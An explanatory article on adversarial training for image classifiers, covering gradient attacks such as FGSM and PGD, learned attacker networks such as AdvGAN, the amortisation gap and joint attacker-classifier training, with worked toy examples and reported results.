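# Adversarial training with a learned attacker: games between a classifier and a network that generates perturbations

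## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. An attack procedure alters the training inputs to provoke mistakes, and the network trains on the altered inputs, with their correct labels, until it makes fewer of those mistakes. The attack is usually a short formula written by a person. In a less common version, a second neural network learns to alter the inputs in ways that increase the first network's error, while the first network learns to reduce that error. Researchers first tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, and in 2025 and 2026 they have been using it to train detectors of machine-made text, images and video.

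The network under attack is a classifier. It takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, gives each of several classes a score, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. It is close to zero when the classifier gives $y$ a high probability and large when it gives nearly all the probability to another class.

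A gradient gives, for each number that could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights on small batches of examples, repeatedly adjusting the weights a little to lower the loss. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss.

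### Adversarial examples and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that very small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The image classifier AlexNet labelled all of the altered photographs "ostrich", although it had classified the originals correctly and the changes were too faint to see. Random noise was much less effective. Digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time.

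Any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness must specify a limit. The change is called the perturbation, $\delta$, and the limit is the budget, $\epsilon$. The most common rule lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move up or down by at most eight of its 256 levels.

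Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Researchers cannot check every allowed perturbation of an image with 3,072 pixel values, so they run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause errors on some of the remaining inputs. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Salvatore and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

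Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the classifier's own weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term to an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and explains that this strong assumption is studied because it tests the worst case. A transfer attack needs no such knowledge, because the attacker computes perturbations on a different model and reuses them. This works because networks share many of their mistakes. Transfer works, but its success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

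### Two gradient attacks

The cheapest white-box attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, and the attack requires only one gradient computation.

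A small example shows why this does so much damage. Suppose a detector (a classifier whose two classes are "genuine" and "fake", or "safe" and "harmful") takes two numbers as input and has weights $w = (2, -1)$. It outputs +1 when the score $w \cdot x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input $(0.6, 0.2)$ has true label +1. Its score is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.2 = 1.0$, so the detector classifies it correctly, and the logistic loss, which is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ for this label, is 0.31.

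To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker decreases the first number, because its weight is positive, and increases the second, because its weight is negative. The worst perturbation is $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon(|2| + |-1|) = 3\epsilon$.

| Budget | Perturbed input | Score | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.31 | +1, correct |
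| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.64 | +1, correct |
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.80 | −1, wrong |

The label flips once the budget exceeds one third. FGSM finds exactly this perturbation because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a single step in the right direction is optimal.

The damage grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$ without changing any input by more than $\epsilon$. The toy detector has $n = 2$ and $m = 1.5$, so shifting its score by one takes a budget of 1/3. With 3,072 weights of the same average size, a budget of about 0.0002 would be enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their own linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0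 to 1. They argue that deep networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Linearly enough to break, at any rate. The slopes of a deep network do change as the input moves, and a single large step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

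Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point within these limits. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method takes steps that increase the loss. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) call this procedure the projected gradient method (PGM) and describe FGSM as its one-step case.

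### Training on the worst case

PGD became the standard attack for training through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, the inner maximisation holds the classifier fixed and finds, for each input, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible. If that average is near zero, no perturbation within the budget does much harm, whatever method an attacker uses to find it.

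Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of training examples, PGD approximates the worst perturbations, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this step reduces the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Under this theorem, if the functions are smooth, the gradient computed at the inner maximum, with the perturbation held fixed, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Their networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

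In the toy detector, one such step with a budget of 0.3 and a learning rate of 1 uses the perturbed input $(0.3, 0.5)$. It moves the weights from $(2, -1)$ to about $(2.14, -0.76)$ and raises the worst-case score from 0.1 to 0.26. The same step on the unaltered input would give weights of about $(2.16, -0.95)$ and a worst-case score of only 0.18. The adversarial step shrinks the second weight more, so the perturbation can lower the score by less.

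Adversarial training depends heavily on how strong the attack is. To test whether PGD gets stuck on weak perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. It reached many different perturbations, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks relying only on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist where gradient-based attacks would not find them. Networks trained at large perturbation budgets on examples from FGSM, a weaker attack, fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

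Their CIFAR-10 classifier, which trained against seven PGD steps of two pixel levels each with a budget of eight, got these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer: PGD on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer: PGD on a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Perturbations made for an undefended network lower this classifier's accuracy by barely one point (last row), so testing it with transfer attacks alone would have made it look almost immune. Its accuracy in the first row is lower than the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

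Both numbers have since improved, but robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the most effective and practical way to make a network robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robustness with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the standard set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The models' mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy. Some of that gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different architectures. Compared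 with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

Robust accuracy probably cannot reach 100% on this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from models of different sizes and predicted that it would level off near 90%. In a small trial, they estimated that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

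### What a learned attacker changes

FGSM and PGD are fixed attacks in the sense that they follow the same rule throughout training: take the sign of the gradient, move by $\alpha$, project, and repeat a set number of times. The perturbations themselves change during training because they depend on the current weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues already described adversarial training as continually refreshing the supply of examples to suit the current model. In the toy detector, the rule gives $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ only while the second weight is negative. If training pushed that weight above zero, the same rule would give $(-\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. Because the rule is fixed, anyone can work out the perturbation PGD will produce from the classifier, the labelled input and the random starting point.

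A learned attacker is a network with its own weights, $\phi$, which training adjusts to raise the classifier's loss. The perturbation therefore depends on $\phi$ as well as on the image and the classifier, so the same image and classifier can yield one perturbation early in training and a different one later.

A learned attacker could reduce computation and avoid some weaknesses of hand-written attacks. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the classifier, so training against seven steps takes roughly eight times as many passes as ordinary training, and the attack starts afresh for every image. An attacker network shares one set of weights across all images, and Jiang and colleagues argue that it can learn structure that the perturbations have in common. Among the weaknesses of hand-written rules, Croce and Hein single out PGD's constant step size, which someone has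 to choose in advance and which strongly affects how well the attack works. These reasons don't establish that a trained network does better in practice, and it has to learn to attack a classifier that keeps changing.

The pattern for training two networks against each other comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a synthetic sample, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compete over a single quantity:

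$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell real samples from synthetic ones and improving the generator's ability to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper compares the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. In the ideal solution, the synthetic samples follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

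Researchers began adapting this scheme to adversarial training in 2017. A GAN's generator makes samples from noise, but an attacker network normally starts from a real training input and may alter it only within the budget. It succeeds when the classifier gets the label wrong. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, note that the discriminator in a GAN is a helper that one can discard after training, whereas here one keeps the classifier and may also use the attacker to test other models. Training a GAN succeeds when the discriminator can only guess, which would be a failure for the classifier here. The budget also has to be small enough that the altered input can still be classified correctly.

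## Training a network to attack a fixed classifier

The simplest learned attacker works against a classifier that has finished training. The classifier's weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and training adjusts only the attacker's weights $\phi$, so as to raise the classifier's average loss over $n$ training inputs:

$$\max_\phi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\; x_i + \delta_\phi(x_i),\; y_i\big)$$

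An early version, *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017), attacked classifiers of digits and photographs. Another, *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017), used a small network of three fully connected layers and gave it the true label along with the image.

### From the image to the perturbation and back

One training step goes as follows:

1. The image enters the attacker. For colour photographs this is usually an encoder-decoder: convolutional layers shrink the image to a coarse grid, further layers process the grid, and upsampling layers restore the original size. The result is one raw number $h$ for each pixel value.
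2. A final layer applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by the budget. The perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(h)$, so no setting of $\phi$ can exceed the budget.
3. The altered image $x' = x + \delta$ enters the classifier, and the loss compares the output with the true label.
4. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier to the altered image, then through the tanh layer into $\phi$. The attacker's weights take a small step that raises the loss.

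The frozen classifier still takes part in the last step, because the gradient has to travel through its weights to reach the attacker. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\phi L = \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L$$

The factor on the right is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which FGSM and PGD also compute. PGD uses it to change a single image, while here it updates the weights of the network that generates the perturbations for every image. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this kind of training in general in the same way.

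The toy detector from the previous section, with weights $(2, -1)$, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the attacker consists of just two adjustable numbers $a = (a_1, a_2)$ and outputs $\epsilon \tanh(a)$. It starts at $a = (0, 0)$ and trains on the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ with a budget of 0.3 and a learning rate of 10:

| Training steps | Perturbation | Detector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.31 |
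| 1 | (−0.277, 0.200) | 0.58 |
| 2 | (−0.289, 0.273) | 0.62 |
| Best possible | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.64 |

FGSM reaches the last row in one step. The attacker only approaches it, and increasingly slowly, because tanh flattens near its limits. At the start, a small change in $a_1$ changes the perturbation by 0.3 times as much, but after one step it changes it by only 0.04 times as much.

### Keeping the perturbation small

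Wang and Yu use the scaled tanh layer. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, clip the raw output at $\pm\epsilon$ instead, because in their experience tanh drove most of the values to exactly −1 or 1 and made the perturbations less varied. But clipping also has flat regions. When a raw value lies outside the budget, changing it slightly doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. Extreme values aren't in themselves a fault in an attack, since FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. Variety matters more when the perturbations will be used as training data.

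*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) imposes a hard limit in a third way, by multiplying the network's whole output $h$ by $\min(1, \epsilon / \|h\|)$, where $\|h\|$ is the size of the output. With a per-pixel budget, one very large value therefore causes all the others to be scaled down, whereas tanh limits each pixel separately.

Baluja and Fischer set no limit at all on the perturbation. The attackers in their digit experiments output a complete altered image, and the tanh in the last layer only keeps the pixel values valid. To discourage large changes, they added a penalty to the training loss, which here the attacker minimises:

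$$\beta \, L_2(x, x') + L_2\big(f(x'), \, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

The first term measures the distance between the original and altered images. In the second, $f$ is the classifier's output and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker aims for. The function $r$ takes the classifier's output on the original image and gives class $t$ the highest score while keeping the other classes in the same order, so a 3 altered to look like a 7 to the classifier should still have 3 as its second-highest class. The formula doesn't use true labels, so the attacker can train on unlabelled images.

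The weight $\beta$ balances the two aims. With one of their three architectures, the classifier took 69.1% of the altered digits for the target class at $\beta = 0.010$, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001, but the digits looked less and less like the originals. This makes a success rate under a soft penalty hard to interpret, and Poursaeed and colleagues object that without a fixed bound the changes may become detectable.

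Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, brought in a third network. Their method, AdvGAN, adds a GAN-style discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \|\delta\|_2 - c)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the classifier outputs the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is low when the discriminator fails to spot the alteration. The last term, a hinge penalty, costs nothing until the perturbation's overall size passes $c$.

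They compared three training losses on handwritten digits, limiting every perturbation to 0.3 per pixel. The attack succeeded 86.2% of the time with a plain size penalty, 91.1% with the hinge penalty, and 98.3% with the full loss, which includes the discriminator. The first improvement is easy to understand, since a plain penalty shrinks the perturbation even when it is well within the limit. The second is more surprising, because also requiring realism ought to make the attack harder. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator. They wanted a single perturbation that would work on all of a large set of photographs, so the two findings may not conflict, but adding a discriminator clearly doesn't always help.

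It is also unclear how much realism the discriminator added. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.01, and a limit that tight might have produced the same result without a discriminator. Attackers have since used stronger models of real images, such as diffusion models and other pretrained image generators. According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), these attacks tend to produce more natural-looking perturbations.

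### The amortisation gap

A network that serves every input has to compromise. Whatever its weights are, its output for a given input is one allowed perturbation, and the loss there cannot exceed the highest loss that any allowed perturbation produces on that input. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$\max_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L\big(\theta, x_i + \delta_\phi(x_i), y_i\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

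The right-hand side is the inner maximisation of adversarial training. The amortisation gap is the difference between this maximum and the average loss that the attacker reaches. Part of the gap arises because no single setting of $\phi$ is best for all inputs, and part because training fails to find the best setting. Inputs that the attacker did not train on can widen the gap.

The toy detector illustrates the first cause. Take two inputs, $(0.6, 0.2)$ with label +1 and $(-0.6, -0.2)$ with label −1, and a budget of 0.3. The worst perturbation is $(-0.3, +0.3)$ for the first and $(+0.3, -0.3)$ for the second, and each raises the loss on its input to 0.64. If the attacker must add the same perturbation to both inputs, its best choice is either one of these. The loss then rises to 0.64 on one input and falls to 0.14 on the other, for an average of 0.39, so the amortisation gap is 0.25. In a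 linear detector the worst perturbation depends only on the label, so giving the attacker the label closes the gap.

The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, models that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. One of the model's networks estimates a set of numbers for each image, which one could instead optimise separately for each image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) compared the two methods in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. The gap in log-likelihood was 1.34 on handwritten digits, 4.22 on small pictures of clothing and 37.47 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. A larger network reduced the first two to 1.11 and 3.09. If the same holds for attackers, the gap should grow with the difficulty of the images and shrink, but not vanish, as the attacker gets bigger.

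For attackers, the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on each input has to be estimated with PGD. PGD may miss that maximum, so the measured difference in loss is only a lower bound on the true gap.

In exchange for the gap, the attack becomes very cheap once training is over. "Amortisation" means spreading a cost, and here the cost of many separate searches goes into training the network once. A new image then takes one forward pass through the attacker, with no gradient and no access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this the semi-white-box setting, because the attacker needs the classifier's weights during training but not afterwards. They report these times for 1,000 adversarial examples:

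| Attack | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN, after training | under 0.01 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds |
| Optimising each image separately | over 3 hours |

The first row leaves out the attacker's training. Baluja and Fischer trained their attackers against a large photograph classifier in hours, whereas the classifier had taken weeks to train. Training an attacker is worthwhile if the classifier stays the same, but the attacker has to be retrained when the classifier changes.

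Sharing weights across images may also strengthen the attack. Amos suggests that a learned optimiser can succeed on some problems where a gradient search from scratch does poorly. The inequality above allows this because it limits the attacker only to the best perturbation that exists, which PGD may not find.

In two experiments on handwritten digits, a trained attacker network caused more errors than the gradient attack the classifier had been trained to resist. Xiao and colleagues attacked a public classifier that Mądry's group had trained against PGD, and its accuracy was 88.93% under AdvGAN, compared with 93.66% under PGD. Hamm and Mehra put a digit classifier through 80 rounds of FGSM attacks and retraining. A new FGSM attack with a budget of 0.2 (on pixels running from −1 to 1) then caused a 13.1% error rate, while an attacker network trained against the same classifier with the same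 budget caused a 100% error rate.

On colour photographs the order reverses, and PGD is the stronger attack. Baytaş and Deb trained AdvGAN against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of the kind that Mądry's group built. AdvGAN lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 87.25% to 84.98%, whereas twenty steps of PGD nearly halve it. AdvGAN reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 10.89%, and PGD reduced it to zero.

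### What the attacker receives as input

An attacker can tailor its perturbation only to the information it receives. Wang and Yu measured how much this matters by training four attackers against the same undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 8/256. Two received the image and had the same layout, but one had eight times as many filters per layer. The third received only the true label, and the fourth only random noise. Wang and Yu then tested the same perturbations on a second undefended classifier, which had the same design but was trained from a different random initialization.

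| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked classifier | Accuracy of the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 90.54% |
| Noise only | 45.27% | 58.68% |
| Image, narrow network | 31.07% | 41.40% |
| Label only | 11.17% | 23.29% |
| Image, wide network | 6.08% | 14.74% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.32% | 22.88% |

The noise-fed attacker receives no information about the image it will alter. Producing different patterns from different noise doesn't help it against a fixed classifier, because the average loss over many patterns can't exceed the loss from the best one. So it can do no better than the best universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. That is already enough to halve the accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues built a universal perturbation directly by feeding their network one fixed noise pattern. With a budget of 10 pixel levels, it changed the predicted class of 80%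 to 84% of photographs, depending on the classifier.

An attacker whose only input is the label can produce only one pattern per class. Wang and Yu point out that their trained label-fed network, despite its many weights, is equivalent to ten fixed images, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Those images did nearly as much damage as the wide image-fed network and twenty points more than the narrow one, which suggests that most of this classifier's weakness is shared across the images in a class. An image-fed attacker can in principle do everything a label-fed one can, provided the image reveals the class, but a small network may not have the capacity both to recognise the class and to produce a good perturbation.

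Only an attacker that takes the image as input can fit its perturbation to the individual picture, for example by following the outline of an object, but such attackers don't always do this. When Baluja and Fischer trained networks to output just a perturbation for photographs, the networks added almost the same one to every image, usually along the edges or in a corner. One network that targeted the class "soccer ball" drew part of a ghostly ball on every image. *NAT* (2025) reports the same uniformity in more recent attackers and attributes it to training that disrupts only a few of the classifier's internal units, all of which represent similar concepts. The survey *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) classes attackers that take the image as input as universal for a different reason, which is that one trained network serves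 every image. Some later designs also give the attacker the classifier's gradient as input.

The right-hand column of the table shows an advantage of learned attacks. PGD was stronger against the classifier it used to compute its perturbations, but the wide attacker was stronger against the second one, perhaps because a shared network has less room to exploit the quirks of one classifier on one image. Learned attacks don't always transfer well. One of Baluja and Fischer's digit attackers succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier but on only 8% to 29% against four others. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the two unseen ones from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. The attacker in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), which targets detectors of machine-made images, is also appealing because it can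 be reused.

Wang and Yu tested the four attackers on defended classifiers. The attackers lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained against PGD by at most 1.2 points, and that of a classifier trained jointly with an attacker network by 2 to 7 points. But these attacks were transferred from the undefended classifier, and transfer attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as they did in tests by Mądry's group.

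When Wang and Yu retrained the attackers on each defended classifier, the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 75.30% to 70.15% at worst. The jointly trained classifier's accuracy fell much further, from 91.08% to 53.68%, under a new attacker of the same design as the one it had trained against. They conclude that the PGD-trained classifier is so robust that the attackers can learn little from it. But PGD itself lowered that classifier's accuracy to 41.16%, so there were many harmful perturbations that the networks failed to find. The best attacker had come within five points of PGD on the undefended classifier, but it was 29 points short on the PGD-trained one. One possible reason is that adversarial training removes the weaknesses common to many images and leaves those peculiar to each image, which a shared network is poorly suited to find.

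## Training the attacker and the classifier together

In joint training, both networks start with random weights. The attacker first practises on a classifier that has learned nothing, and it has to keep up as the classifier improves. Wang and Yu write the contest as a single quantity $F$, which the classifier lowers and the attacker raises:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; F(\theta, \phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\; x_i + \delta_\phi(x_i),\; y_i\big)$$

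The left-hand sum is the loss on clean images, and the right-hand sum is the loss on attacked ones. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and Yu use 1. The attacker's weights $\phi$ appear only in the right-hand sum, so the left-hand sum affects only the classifier, helping it stay accurate on clean images. Some methods with fixed attacks, including TRADES and MART, also mix the two losses for this purpose, as Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*.

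Because of the amortisation gap, the classifier's loss on the learned attacker's perturbations can be low while worse perturbations remain within the budget, where a white-box attacker can still find them. Wang and Yu accept this limitation. Their main aim is to resist transfer attacks, and they argue that an attacker whose perturbations don't depend directly on the classifier's weights is closer to an outsider who doesn't know those weights.

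### The training loop

Training alternates between the two players:

```
start θ and φ at random values
repeat:
    sample a batch of labelled images (x, y)
    repeat K times:                          # attacker steps, θ fixed
        δ = attacker's perturbation for x
        φ = φ + η_A · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to φ
    δ = attacker's new perturbation for x
    θ = θ − η_C · gradient of [L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ, y)]
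                  with respect to θ          # classifier step, φ fixed
```

The learning rates $\eta_A$ and $\eta_C$ set how far each network moves per step. Wang and Yu take $K = 5$ attacker steps on each batch because the classifier otherwise tended to overpower the attacker. They also add a gradient-norm penalty to the classifier's loss to damp oscillation. Their CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200,000 classifier steps on batches of 64 images, or 256 passes through the training set. Neither network needed pretraining.

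These attacker steps use up much of the time that a learned attack is supposed to save. Each one needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, just as a PGD step does. With $K = 5$, joint training therefore needs at least about as much computation as training against five-step PGD, and the attacker's own computation adds to that. Joint training can need much less computation than multi-step PGD training only when $K$ is small.

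The classifier step is simpler in one respect than in PGD training. A PGD perturbation depends on the classifier's weights, and Mądry's group needed Danskin's theorem to justify ignoring that dependence. An attacker that receives only the image produces the same perturbation whatever $\theta$ is, as long as $\phi$ stays fixed, so the update follows the exact gradient of $F$ with respect to $\theta$. This lowers the loss against the current attacker, but not necessarily against the best attacker the network could become.

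### Two rounds by hand

The toy detector illustrates the difference. It again starts with weights $(2, -1)$ and trains on the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ with label +1, now with a budget of 0.4. The attacker consists of two numbers $v = (v_1, v_2)$, both starting at zero, and outputs $0.4 \tanh(v)$. Each round has one attacker step with a learning rate of 5 and one detector step with a learning rate of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the detector trains only on the attacked input.

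At the start, the score is 1.0, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.269. Multiplying by the weights and by the slope of the tanh layer, which is 0.4 at zero, gives a gradient of $(-0.215, 0.108)$ for $v$. The attacker's step moves $v$ to $(-1.076, 0.538)$, and the perturbation becomes $(-0.317, 0.197)$. The detector then receives $(0.283, 0.397)$, and its score drops to 0.17. The detector's step raises the score on that input to 0.28.

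| After | Perturbation | Detector's weights | Score under the attacker | Score under the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Attacker step 1 | (−0.317, 0.197) | (2, −1) | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| Detector step 1 | (−0.317, 0.197) | (2.13, −0.82) | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Attacker step 2 | (−0.377, 0.316) | (2.13, −0.82) | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Detector step 2 | (−0.377, 0.316) | (2.24, −0.57) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

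After one round, the detector correctly classifies everything the attacker has produced, but the worst allowed perturbation, $(-0.4, 0.4)$, still fools it. Testing robustness with only the training attacker would miss this error, which the second round fixes. Training with FGSM, which immediately finds the worst perturbation of a linear detector, would have needed only one round, after which the worst score would have been 0.02.

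However, the attacker's second step starts from the $v$ that its first step produced, whereas FGSM and PGD start afresh on every batch. In a real network, the full set of weights $\phi$ carries over from step to step.

### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, used an early version of this loop with $K = 1$. Their two networks minimise separate losses:

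$$L_{\text{attacker}} = p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{classifier}} = \tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of the altered image. The attacker is trained to lower this probability while keeping the perturbation small. The classifier's loss is the same as Wang and Yu's with $\lambda = 1$, apart from the factor of one half.

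The number $c$ controls the size of the perturbation in place of a fixed budget, and Lee and colleagues had to search for a good value. If $c$ is too low, the attacker makes enormous changes, and if it is too high, the attacker makes no changes. They see the softer limit as an advantage because some images need only a tiny change to fool the classifier and others need a large one, and an attack that changes all images by the same amount can't adapt to this.

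Wang and Yu object that the two losses don't form a single minimax problem. The size penalty appears only in the attacker's loss. The attacker's loss also uses the probability of the true class, whereas the classifier's loss uses the logarithm of that probability, and this changes which images most affect the attacker's training. Suppose the classifier gives the true class of an image a probability of 0.01. If its score on that image changes slightly, the logistic loss changes 0.99 times as much, but the probability changes only 0.0099 times as much. Images that already fool the classifier therefore have little effect on an attacker trained to lower the probability, but still have a large effect on one trained to raise the logistic loss.

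The attacker in this method is a stack of eight convolutional layers. Its input is the gradient of the true class's probability with respect to each pixel, not the image itself. Lee and colleagues argue that one attacker step per round is enough, because the attacker stays close to its best setting as long as the classifier changes slowly. Their learning rates fit this argument badly, because they made the classifier change much faster than the attacker. They trained both networks with Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, and set the rate to 0.001 for the classifier and 0.000001 for the attacker. The method may have worked anyway because the input gradient comes from the current classifier, so the perturbation changes with the classifier even when the attacker's weights hardly move.

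The clearest result concerns accuracy on unaltered images. Lee and colleagues trained each classifier 50 times from different starting weights and averaged the test accuracy. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 that has 100 classes. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
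|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Random perturbations | 77.59% | 44.43% |
| FGSM | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| Attacker network | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Attacker network and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

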